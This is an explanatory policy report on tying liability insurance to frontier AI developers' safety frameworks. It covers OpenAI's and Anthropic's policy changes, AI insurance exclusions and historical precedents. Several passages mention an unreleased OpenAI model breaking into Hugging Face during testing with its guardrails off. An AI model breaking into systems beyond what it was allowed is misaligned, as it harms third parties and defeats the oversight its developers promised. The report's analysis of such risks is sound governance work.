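# Insurance conditions tied to AI developers' safety policies

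## What would it mean to tie insurance to an AI safety policy?

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, publish policies called safety frameworks. A framework states which dangerous capabilities the developer tests its models for and which safeguards it applies at each level of capability. Developers first wrote these frameworks voluntarily, and they can rewrite them. A weakening is a change to a framework, or to practice under it, that lowers the protection the developer earlier promised. Insurance is one proposed check on weakening. If dropping safeguards made a developer's insurance lapse, pay less or cost more, weakening could cost the developer money, and someone outside the company would have a financial reason to notice it.

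A fire insurer may require a warehouse owner to keep the sprinklers working, and may refuse to pay for a fire if the owner had turned them off. An adherence condition is any term in an insurance policy that similarly makes cover, or its price, depend on an AI developer keeping the promises in its published safety framework. How much such a term could achieve depends first on what developers have promised.

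### What a framework contains, and how it changes

The *Preparedness Framework* from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is a fairly typical AI safety policy. The second version, issued in April 2025, covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In all three areas it focuses on "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars.

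OpenAI set two thresholds in each area. A model is at the "High" level in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered, in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI promised not to release such a model without safeguards against misuse and a set standard of security. The "Critical" level covers qualitatively new dangers, such as a model that helps an expert develop a novel agent as dangerous as the worst known ones. At that level, OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

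Staff run automated tests on each new model and write up the results. An internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards suffice, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its advice. Much of this is judgment, since the group weighs "the totality of available evidence" and the safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. These promises contain few numbers that an insurer could write into a contract.

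The 2025 version also added a clause that lets OpenAI lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when it appeared. The conditions do constrain OpenAI, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Because the clause is part of the framework, a developer that uses it lowers its safeguards without breaking any promise, so an adherence condition that only required OpenAI to "follow its framework" would not catch this.

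OpenAI has since reopened the document. On August 18, 2026, it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that Astra, then an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had paused about two weeks of training, put its largest run on hold, and begun rewriting the framework. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during testing, and OpenAI had not been running its new monitoring on that model. The strictest part of the 2025 text was therefore being revised at about the time it began to apply. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, and one of its August changes made its rules stricter by requiring the monitoring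 on its most capable training runs. An adherence condition that penalized every change would also penalize that stricter requirement.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, changed its policy more. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, restated a public commitment, first made in 2023, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Graded standards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs) set out the safeguards. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards and Anthropic could not provide them, even through interim measures, the company would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), depending on which safeguards were missing. It would also pause the training of comparable models until the ASL-3 security standard was in place.

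Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.4 (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. It separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
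|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must hold back a model | Whenever it lacks the required safeguards | When it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or when all its competitors at that level can make a strong case for safety and it cannot yet match them |
| Models that give expert-level help with chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic expects to require ASL-4, a standard it has yet to write | Anthropic will apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3; it recommends a higher standard for the industry |
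| Models that dramatically speed up AI research | At least ASL-4 security, against theft by states | Security research projects, close logging of internal development, alignment tests and outside review; protection against top-tier states is an industry recommendation |
| Public accounts of risk | Summaries of test and safeguard reports when it deploys a model | Risk Reports every three to six months |

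The thresholds in the middle rows are worded somewhat differently in the two versions, so the comparison is approximate, but the direction of the first row is clear enough. Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. The company added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

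The old promise was also less absolute than it sounded. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic had kept the right to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The rewrite turned that exception into the structure of the policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organization GovAI, warns that other companies could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but on balance prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company would not keep. That may be right, but the change would still count as a weakening for an insurer who had priced coverage on the earlier text.

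Some of the new promises would suit an insurer better than the old ones. For example, an insurer could check whether Anthropic has published a Risk Report within six months and get a yes-or-no answer. But where a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic promises either to follow the description or to report noteworthy departures from it. It also promises to make a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly raise the risk. Under those terms, a developer can drop a safeguard, disclose the change, and still comply.

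The contract would also have to state which version of the safety policy applies, because the policy may change during the coverage period. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Liability coverage commonly lasts a year, so a contract signed in January 2026 would have spanned all five revisions, though most of the changes were small.

### What the law already requires

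Two American states now make some of these promises legally binding. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended in 2026 to bring it close to California's law, imposes a similar duty from January 1, 2027. Its penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

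Neither statute stops a developer from weakening its framework, as long as it follows the version in force and is open about changes. The document that satisfies the statute is also not always the developer's best-known one. Anthropic covers its SB 53 obligations in separate documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is likewise separate from its Preparedness Framework, which describes the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anyone drafting an adherence condition has to choose between the statutory document, which is backed by a regulator, and the voluntary one, which may commit the developer to more.

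The penalties are also small compared with the cost of some safeguards. OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing a training run needs, according to Constantin. For a hypothetical run that uses $100 million of computing, that is $20 million, while the fine for a single violation is at most $1 million. Advocates of an insurance condition hope it would make violations cost developers more.

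### How liability insurance works

Liability insurance pays what the insured owes to others for harm, and usually the cost of defending the claim. Suppose a developer pays a premium of $2 million for a year's cover. The developer bears the first $5 million of any loss (the retention), and the insurer pays up to $50 million above that (the limit). Criminals use the developer's model to shut down a hospital group's computers, and the hospitals sue. The developer spends $2 million on lawyers and agrees to pay the hospitals $30 million to settle. Of the $32 million loss, the developer pays $5 million and the insurer pays $27 million.

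If the loss had been $200 million, the developer would have paid its $5 million, the insurer would have paid $50 million, and the developer would also have paid the remaining $145 million.

An adherence condition would penalize the developer if it had quietly switched off a safeguard that its framework promised. If the condition ends cover, the developer owes the whole $32 million. If it halves the insurer's payment, the developer's share rises from $5 million to $18.5 million. A milder version leaves the payout unchanged but raises the next year's premium, say from $2 million to $3 million. Under the harsher versions, a developer that cannot find the money leaves the hospitals unpaid, so the penalty for its broken promise falls partly on the people the promise was meant to protect.

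A developer buys this cover through several policies. General liability insurance covers bodily injury and property damage. Technology errors and omissions insurance covers customers' financial losses when a product or service fails. Cyber insurance covers the developer's own costs and other parties' claims after intrusions and data leaks. Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance covers managers sued over how they ran the company, often by its shareholders. One disaster could trigger several of these policies at once or cause losses that none of them covers, and some insurers now exclude AI losses. Insurers in turn buy insurance from reinsurers. An insurer that cannot pass on part of a very large risk will usually sell less cover for it, so reinsurers influence which conditions the market offers.

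Arguments about insurance and safety often involve two ideas from economics. Moral hazard means that an insured party has less incentive to take care because someone else bears the loss. A developer with $50 million of cover, for example, has less reason to spend $20 million on monitoring. A firm is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the damages it could owe, which leaves it with too little reason to avoid causing them. A company worth $50 billion that might cause $500 billion of harm can lose only a tenth of that amount. Safety frameworks exist to address harm on roughly that scale, going by OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

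### The chain behind the proposal

The proposal relies on a series of steps, each of which can fail. A developer becomes liable when its model causes harm or someone uses the model to cause harm, so it wants insurance. The insurer provides cover on the condition that the developer follows its safety policy. If the developer then weakens its safeguards, it loses cover, gets less of it or pays more for it, and the prospect of these penalties keeps it to its promises.

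Harm does not always produce liability. The hospitals in the example would have to show that the developer was legally at fault and that the harm would not have happened without its model, even though criminals directly caused it. A dangerous release that happens to hurt nobody creates no claim, and a catastrophe on the largest scale might leave few people able to sue.

Liability does not always create demand for insurance. A rich developer can decide to bear its own losses, and one that could pay little of a court judgment gains little from insuring damages it would never have paid. This is the main reason some people want the law to make insurance compulsory. Compulsory insurance would also make losing cover matter immediately, because the developer could not operate without it, whereas losing voluntary cover has no effect until somebody sues.

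The insurer might not require the developer to follow its safety policy. It might instead decline the risk, exclude AI from coverage, or lose the business to a competitor that offers the same limit with fewer questions. If it does ask for the condition, it might draft it badly. A promise to follow "the framework as amended from time to time" would bind the developer to almost nothing, since the developer writes the amendments.

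A breach may also have no consequences for the developer. The insurer has to find out about it, be willing to risk losing a customer by acting on it, and persuade a court that the lapse was serious enough to matter. Some lapses are clearly minor. Anthropic (2026) recorded on its updates page that, after the first year of its policy, it found it had finished one round of model evaluations three days after the policy's three-month deadline. It judged the risk minimal and changed the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed testing. A condition requiring strict adherence could have put the company's cover in doubt over those three days. If the condition instead followed the developer's latest text, the longer interval would have taken effect without any objection from the insurer.

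## Do insurers cover AI risk today or exclude it?

An adherence condition can only influence a developer that has insurance to lose. In late 2026 the leading developers have some cover, but very little compared with the harm their frameworks are meant to prevent. Ordinary businesses that use AI are better placed for now, because most of their older policies don't mention AI and so may cover its risks by default, which insurance lawyers call "silent AI". Over the past year many American insurers have obtained permission to end this default cover.

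Much of the public information about this market comes from *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Fathom, a nonprofit that wants governments to license private bodies to verify AI systems, sponsored the research, and the paper recommends such licensing. Its central claim is that insurers are regulating AI "by withdrawal", with most reserving the right to refuse cover instead of telling customers which precautions would earn it. If that is correct, it is a problem for adherence conditions, which need an insurer willing to bargain.

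### The wording of the exclusions

Most American general liability insurers build their policies from standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk. An insurer alters a standard policy by attaching an extra page called an endorsement. In January 2026 ISO introduced optional endorsements that exclude generative AI. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. According to *Arising Out of AI* (Lyons, 2026), ISO defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or trained model that can create content or responses, including text, images, audio, video and code.

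A general liability policy has two main parts. Coverage A pays for bodily injury and property damage, and Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. CG 40 47 excludes generative AI from both parts, while CG 40 48 excludes it only from Coverage B. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) cites Verisk's description of a third exclusion, CG 35 08, which applies to bodily injury and property damage under the separate cover for a company's products and finished work.

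Suppose a chatbot defames one person and gives another advice that poisons him. An insurer that had attached CG 40 48 to the policy could refuse the defamation claim but might still have to pay for the poisoning. With CG 40 47, it could refuse both. A bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements would lose little of its cover this way, but a company whose main product is a generative model would lose most of what it bought the policy for. It would still be covered for things like a visitor slipping in the lobby.

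W.R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, went further in 2025 with what it calls an "absolute" AI exclusion. Berkley wrote it for D&O, errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies, the last of which cover people who manage things like employee pension plans. The exclusion bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS objects that a plaintiff's lawyer could strip the defendant of cover just by mentioning AI in a complaint, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

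According to Insurance Journal, Berkley's exclusion also extends to the insured's own AI policies and procedures. If shareholders sued a developer's directors for abandoning its safety framework, the insurer could argue that the claim concerned those policies and procedures, and refuse to pay. It could do the same even if the directors had fully followed the framework and the shareholders were wrong. Unlike a condition, the exclusion treats a developer that spends heavily on monitoring its models the same as one that spends nothing. The only reason it gives either to be careful is that they now bear their own losses.

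AIG has also filed an exclusion. In its filing, it called generative AI a "wide-ranging technology" and predicted that claims would probably increase over time. AIG has since said that it has no current plans to use the exclusion, so an insurer may file one simply to have the option. CSIS lists other insurers as actively filing AI exclusions, including Great American, Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, Tokio Marine and Fairfax.

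### Filed, approved and in use

Before an exclusion reaches a customer, the insurer files the wording with state regulators, the regulators approve it, and an underwriter attaches it to a policy, usually at renewal. The public figures cover the first two steps. More than 60 insurance groups have filed AI exclusions, according to CSIS, and most used the ISO forms. The news site The Information reported in April 2026 that state commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages.

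Only the third step changes anybody's cover, and there is little evidence about it. Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, expected rapid adoption but thought its extent would stay unclear until renewals came in. In September, CSIS still described the next round of renewals as the point when exclusions could become normal. As of late 2026, it is safest to say that insurers have widely secured the right to exclude generative AI, but nobody outside the industry can say how often they use it.

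Even a good count of filings would miss part of the market, because large or unusual risks often go to "surplus lines" insurers, which American states generally do not require to file their wording for approval. A frontier developer is a large and unusual risk, so its insurers may have excluded or covered almost anything without it appearing in public filings.

One widely repeated figure makes insurers' retreat from AI risk look more complete than it is. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, published a table that sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight kinds of corporate policy. CSIS counts 90 of the 112 combinations, or about 80 percent, as excluded. But companies buy different policies for different risks, and nobody expects a cyber policy to pay for discriminatory hiring. If exactly one policy fully covered each risk, 98 combinations, or 88 percent,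 would still be counted as excluded. The table is more informative about which risks have cover at all. Some have none under any of the eight policies, but general and product liability policies still covered bodily injury and property damage from AI defects. CG 40 47 and CG 35 08 would remove that cover.

Silent cover can also fail without an AI exclusion. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend the company against thousands of claims that it had negligently designed addictive social media products. Those claims were not about generative AI, but insurers could make a similar argument if a developer were accused of designing a dangerous model.

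Insurers' retreat from AI coverage may slow. McMullin pointed out that broad exclusions make a policy less attractive when nearly every business uses AI, and that some insurers may prefer to cover the risk for an extra premium. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two leading scholars of insurance law, argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove "exaggerated or unwarranted". They noted that insurers were already paying some AI claims under existing policies, and they expected a dedicated market to develop as it did for cyber insurance. For ordinary business uses of AI, this seems plausible to me only in the sense that someone will eventually sell the cover.

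 It is harder to extend to the developers themselves, whose possible losses are much larger and resemble one another much less.

Insurers are cautious about AI for fairly ordinary reasons. They price a risk from past losses, and AI losses have ranged from 812 Canadian dollars, over a false answer from Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. They also collect little information about customers' AI use when they sell a policy, according to a 2025 survey of 144 market participants by Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters in the London insurance market. And one fault can produce many claims. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system that passes an entire defective production run before anyone notices. A fault in a widely used model could lead to claims from thousands of otherwise unrelated companies.

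Lam defends exclusions, arguing that an underwriter who cannot exclude a risk may refuse the customer altogether. The argument has some merit, since a developer with an AI exclusion at least keeps its other cover. ISO confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting more exclusions, this time for agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own).

AI-related lawsuits mostly concern matters that safety frameworks do not address. A Gallagher study cited by Insurance Journal found that these lawsuits increased by 978 percent in the United States between 2021 and 2025. Patent claims made up 11.9 percent of the cases, copyright claims 11.2 percent, and personal injuries such as privacy violations and misuse of personal data 10.2 percent. An insurer setting a developer's premium could use this record to estimate the developer's exposure to copyright suits, but would learn almost nothing from it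 about the developer's safeguards against biological weapons.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to buy

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had secured cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, with help from the insurance broker Aon. Another person familiar with the policy told the newspaper that the amount was much lower.

Even the higher figure, $300 million, would cover only 0.15 percent of a $200 billion loss, which would count as severe harm under OpenAI's framework. Divided among the families of 5,000 people killed, it would come to $60,000 per family before legal costs. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said the industry did not yet have enough capacity (the money that insurers and reinsurers are willing to put at risk) for the companies that provide AI models. CSIS notes that in established lines such as property insurance, a single large company can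 buy several billion dollars of cover.

Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, more than its insurance covered. CSIS says the money came from Anthropic's balance sheet, but other accounts suggest that insurers paid a share. Semafor, citing the Financial Times, reported that "some" of the money would come from Anthropic's own funds, and *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) says that its insurance "didn't fully pay for" the settlement. None of these accounts makes clear how much, if anything, insurers paid.

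Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26 as it prepared to sell shares to the public. The company warned that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). It added that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

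Companies list every risk they can think of in these documents, partly to protect themselves from shareholders who might later say they were not warned. The warning is therefore weak evidence that any insurer has refused to cover Anthropic. It is better evidence that Anthropic does not count on insurance to pay for a catastrophe. A developer that does not rely on insurance in this way has less to fear from an insurer's threat to withdraw.

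Anthropic had revenue of about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, EconoTimes reported. A policy with a $300 million limit would be worth less than 2 percent of that, even if it paid out in full. At the market's present size, an insurer would have very little leverage to enforce a developer's safety framework unless the law or a major customer required the cover.

Developers also limit their liability to customers by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability to a customer at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and Anthropic offers comparable terms. Both make an exception for intellectual property claims, against which they promise to protect their customers. These caps do not bind third parties, so a hospital that had never dealt with OpenAI could sue for its full loss if an OpenAI model helped criminals attack it.

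Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their cyber and platform risks. A captive lets a developer set money aside in an orderly way, but the money is still the developer's own. A captive would also be poor at enforcing an adherence condition, because the parent company would be deciding whether to penalize itself. An outside reinsurer that took on part of the captive's risk could insist on the condition and would have a reason to check that the developer met it.

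### Why older policies would rarely pay for a catastrophe

Even if insurers dropped their AI exclusions, a developer's ordinary policies would pay little after the kind of disaster that safety frameworks describe, because older exclusions written for other disasters would still apply.

Liability policies commonly exclude war. If a government used a stolen model to attack another country's hospitals, the developer's insurer could argue that the losses arose from a hostile act by a state. Insurers do not always win that argument. The drug company Merck fought its insurers over roughly $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which the American government attributed to Russia. An appeals court sided with Merck in 2023, and the parties settled in January 2024. Many insurers have since rewritten their war exclusions to address cyberattacks more explicitly.

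Standard American liability policies also exclude most nuclear accidents, which have their own insurance system. Cyber policies commonly exclude failures of power, telecommunications or internet infrastructure that the insured does not control. If an AI-assisted attack blacked out a region, thousands of businesses could therefore have no cover for their own losses, and the developer's cyber insurer could also have a reason to refuse a claim. Communicable disease exclusions, which many insurers added after the COVID-19 pandemic, are often the obstacle to cover for biological threats.

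Insurers usually treat claims that stem from the same event as one claim, so a single limit applies to all of them. If a developer has a $50 million limit and 10,000 people sue over the same release, they share $50 million, or $5,000 each. Many policies also count legal costs toward the limit, so the lawyers' bills reduce what is left for the people suing.

A limit on the developer's policy protects the insurer that sold it, but not the industry, because a fault can spread to the developer's customers, each of whom may have a policy with its own limit. Kalinich said insurers cannot afford a mistake by one AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". A single insurer could also have covered both the developer and many of its customers, and would then pay on all of those policies at once. CSIS proposes a federal backstop for such losses.

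The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed another gap. It resulted from a test for which OpenAI had switched off its models' safety guardrails. The two companies had no contract, and CSIS reports that Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of what the models did and for $100 million in computing to strengthen the community's defenses. OpenAI had not agreed. A review written with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs advised them to check how their cyber and technology policies define a "user". If a user has to be an employee or a contractor, the policy might not cover what a company's own AI agent does.

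### Cover written for AI

Some insurers sell specialist policies for AI risk. The oldest is aiSure, which the German reinsurer Munich Re has sold since 2018. Munich Re evaluates an AI system before insuring it and agrees with the customer on a minimum level of performance. The policy pays if the system falls below that level. For example, if they agree that a tool for screening mortgage applications should make mistakes in no more than 2 percent of cases, and it makes mistakes in 5 percent, the customer can claim.

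Armilla AI sells cover for AI systems that underperform, give false answers or break regulations, with limits of up to $25 million per customer. It writes the policies on behalf of Chaucer and Axis Capital, two insurers in the Lloyd's of London market. Testudo, which launched its product in January 2026, sells lawsuit cover to medium and large companies that use generative AI. Its policies are "claims-made", meaning they cover claims brought during the policy period even if the mistake happened earlier, subject to any cut-off date in the contract.

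The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million in coverage per customer, the highest limit CSIS reports for any of these specialists. Its policyholders include ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices. AIUC only insures companies certified under AIUC-1, a standard for the safety and reliability of AI agents, and outside evaluators repeat the checks every quarter.

Established insurers have moved more cautiously. In October 2024, AXA XL began offering an addition to its cyber policies for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models. It covers poisoned training data, infringement of usage rights, and violations of the European Union's AI Act, but it does not cover companies that only use a service such as ChatGPT. CFC, a specialist insurer, wrote AI explicitly into seven of its product lines in June 2026. Underwriters at Beazley now require customers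 to answer questions about how they govern their AI.

Most of these products serve businesses that use AI or build modest products with it. In principle, a frontier developer could buy several policies, each starting where the previous one runs out, as large companies often do. Six policies of $50 million would match the $300 million of cover that OpenAI reportedly has. But all six would pay out on the same disaster, and the same few reinsurers might back several of them, so it would be hard to add much more cover.

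AIUC comes closest to what advocates of adherence conditions want. Its cover depends on safety practices that someone other than the customer checks, and the customer cannot loosen the terms on its own because it does not write the standard. But that standard, AIUC-1, deals with how reliably and safely a company's AI agents behave, while a frontier developer's framework must also settle when the company should stop training a model or keep it from the public.

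None of the policies CSIS describes ties coverage or its price to a frontier developer's own safety framework. OpenAI's and Anthropic's insurance contracts are private, so one of them could contain such a term without outsiders knowing.

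## How have liability insurers treated new catastrophic risks before?

Insurers have removed new risks from standard policies several times in the past fifty years. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for an AI insurance market, treats exclusions as a healthy correction of mispriced cover but also as "a market exit, with no clear path to re-entry". In most of the earlier cases, insurers later offered cover again in some form. A condition requiring AI developers to follow their safety policies would have to be part of whatever cover insurers offer again for AI, so the terms on which they resumed cover in the earlier cases matter as much as how quickly they did so.

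### Pollution and asbestos

Standard American liability policies had no pollution exclusion until the early 1970s. The exclusion insurers adopted in 1973 did not apply to pollution that was "sudden and accidental". Insurers meant to pay for a tank that burst and to refuse claims for a tank that had seeped for years. But "sudden" can also mean "unexpected", so some courts found the word ambiguous, and courts usually read an ambiguous policy in the customer's favor. Jeff Foering of Everest Insurance recalled in PropertyCasualty360's *Evolution of the environmental risk market* (2010) that most of these exclusions did not hold up.

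Congress then greatly increased what polluters could owe. The Superfund law of 1980 made the operators of a contaminated site, its past and present owners, and the companies that had carried waste there liable for cleaning it up. They were liable regardless of fault, and any one of them could owe the whole bill. Most liability policies of the time covered damage that happened during the policy period, however late the claim arrived, so companies filed claims with insurers that had covered them decades earlier. PLUS (2025), a professional association for liability underwriters, calls the 1973 exclusion "woefully inadequate" against the new law.

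A general crisis in liability insurance followed in the mid-1980s. Premiums rose steeply, insurers cut their limits, and some towns and day-care centers could not find cover. Insurers blamed courts for expanding liability. Critics replied that insurers had sold cover too cheaply while high interest rates made premiums profitable to invest, and had then panicked. Some large corporations responded by founding their own insurers, ACE in 1985 and XL in 1986, to get high-limit cover.

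In 1986 ISO dropped the "sudden and accidental" exception from its pollution exclusion. The new version, which lawyers call the absolute pollution exclusion, applied to the "actual, alleged or threatened discharge, dispersal" or release of pollutants. Beveridge & Diamond's *Beware of "Absolutes"* (2018) argues that insurers told regulators the exclusion would apply only in limited circumstances, but later tried in court to extend it to pesticide claims. That is a policyholder's view, but it is a good reason to rely on the wording of the AI exclusions more than on how insurers describe them when filing them.

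Pollution cover returned as a separate product. Foering wrote that the real opportunities for pricing environmental risk began with the absolute exclusion, since specialist insurers had little to sell while courts were making insurers pay under ordinary policies. But companies did not have to buy the new policies, and FindLaw's *Environmental Coverage Under Comprehensive General Liability Policies* reported that most businesses exposed to environmental liability had not.

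Manufacturers never really regained insurance cover for asbestos. Asbestos diseases can take decades to appear, and in 1981 a federal appeals court held that every insurer whose policy was in force between a worker's first exposure and the diagnosis could be liable. Insurers began excluding asbestos around the mid-1980s, on no single date and often in their own wording. The exclusions did not apply to policies already sold, and losses on those nearly destroyed Lloyd's of London in the early 1990s. Many victims ended up claiming from trusts that bankrupt manufacturers had set up.

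### The year-2000 bug

Many older computers stored years as two digits and could mistake 2000 for 1900. The consulting firm Gartner estimated that fixing this in the United States would cost $600 billion. In November 1997 the Association of British Insurers circulated a model exclusion for its members to add to policies at renewal. Insurers argued that insurance is for unforeseeable events and that this one was foreseeable, according to *Businesses warned insurers will not cover IT timebomb* (Verity, 1997).

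ISO planned its American year 2000 exclusions for April 1998. Business Insurance's *ISO giving insurers options for covering year 2000 risks* (1997) described four choices for general liability: exclude all year 2000 harm, exclude it only for products and finished work, exclude it everywhere except at named sites, or leave the policy unchanged. The broadest form, reproduced in Kowatch's *Y2K The Millennium Bug*, excluded harm arising "directly or indirectly" from any actual or alleged failure of a computer to recognize the year 2000. It also excluded harm from testing for the problem or repairing it, so a company could have no cover for harm caused by a botched repair.

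GAO's *Year 2000* (1999), a report by Congress's audit office, explained that some insurers left their policy wording unchanged because a court might treat a new exclusion as evidence that the old policy had covered the risk.

Insurers were selling replacement cover before the exclusions arrived. In March 1997, AIG announced a policy with limits of up to $100 million, available after an audit of the customer's repair plans. The broker J&H Marsh & McLennan arranged limits of up to $200 million. These policies were very expensive. James (2025), in *The Untold Story of Risk and Insurance*, recalls AIG premiums of 60 to 80 percent and says that Fidelity paid $75 million for $100 million of cover. At that price, the insurer risked at most $25 million of its own money, before expenses.

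AIG withdrew its policy in August 1998. One of its executives complained that the applicants were no longer people planning for the future: "You're getting desperate people." Economists call this adverse selection, when the customers keenest to buy are the ones most likely to claim. By contrast, a British insurer found almost no demand for two policies covering disputes over electrical goods that failed at the date change, and gave up after selling one policy in total, Insurance Times reported.

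### Terrorism

Before September 11, 2001, American insurers generally included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. Earlier attacks costing hundreds of millions of dollars had done little to change this, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025). The September 11 attacks cost insurers about $32.5 billion in 2001 dollars. Reinsurers bore about two-thirds of the losses, according to the association of state insurance regulators (NAIC 2023). They then sharply cut their terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Insurers that could no longer pass the risk on asked state regulators to let them exclude it, and most regulators agreed. Chicago's O'Hare Airport had to pay more than 275 times as much as before for each dollar of cover.

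Lenders often insist on insurance before they finance a building. Trout wrote in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) that major construction projects and commercial aviation "ground to a halt". The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* reports that cover was largely unavailable for most of 2002, but also reports a dispute over whether this did much economic damage.

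Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002, about 14 months after the September 11 attacks. The act canceled existing terrorism exclusions in commercial policies and required insurers to offer terrorism cover. Under the original terms, the government would pay 90 percent of an insurer's terrorism losses above a deductible. An insurer with a $100 million deductible and $600 million of claims would have paid $150 million, and the government $450 million. The government could recover some of its money afterwards but charged no premium in advance.

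Congress intended the program to last three years. Lawmakers have since extended it several times, and as of September 2025 it was due to expire at the end of 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

### Silent cyber

Insurers learned from the 2017 NotPetya attack how much cyber risk they had taken on without pricing it. The attack cost them about $3 billion, by Trout's figures, much of it under policies not designed for cyberattacks. Merck, for example, claimed against its property insurers.

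Lloyd's responded by requiring its underwriters to state in each policy whether it covered or excluded cyber losses, beginning with property business in 2020. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) describes the same split emerging for AI, with some insurers writing explicit cover and others writing exclusions. Customers who lost silent cyber cover could at least buy a separate cyber policy because that market already existed, though CSIS estimates that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature.

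In August 2022 Lloyd's narrowed separate cyber policies as well. From March 31, 2023, its underwriters had to exclude losses from war and from state-backed cyberattacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function. A company hit by ordinary ransomware could still claim. This is probably the best guide among these cases to where AI insurance is heading. An insurer could cover a chatbot's mistakes but exclude large-scale attacks and leave out most of the risks that a frontier developer's safety framework addresses.

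### What brought cover back

| Risk | Trigger | Main exclusion | Replacement | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution | Court rulings and the 1980 Superfund law | 1973, made near-absolute in 1986 | Separate environmental policies | Developed gradually after 1986 |
| Asbestos | Mass claims on old policies | Around the mid-1980s | Very little for manufacturers | Never fully returned |
| Year-2000 bug | A known date | 1997–98 | A few expensive policies, most with audits | On sale before the exclusions |
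| Terrorism | September 11 attacks | 2001–02 | Private cover with federal loss-sharing | About 14 months |
| Cyber | NotPetya | From 2020; state-backed attacks from 2023 | Separate cyber policies | Already on sale; about 20 years to mature |

Losses were correlated in every row, so many policies could have to pay at once. An insurer can absorb a warehouse fire because most of the other warehouses it insures don't burn that year, but a single attack or date can affect thousands of customers together. A court ruling can have the same effect, as when one on the word "sudden" changed what insurers owed on many policies they had already sold. Correlation therefore explains why insurers left, but not why some returned sooner than others.

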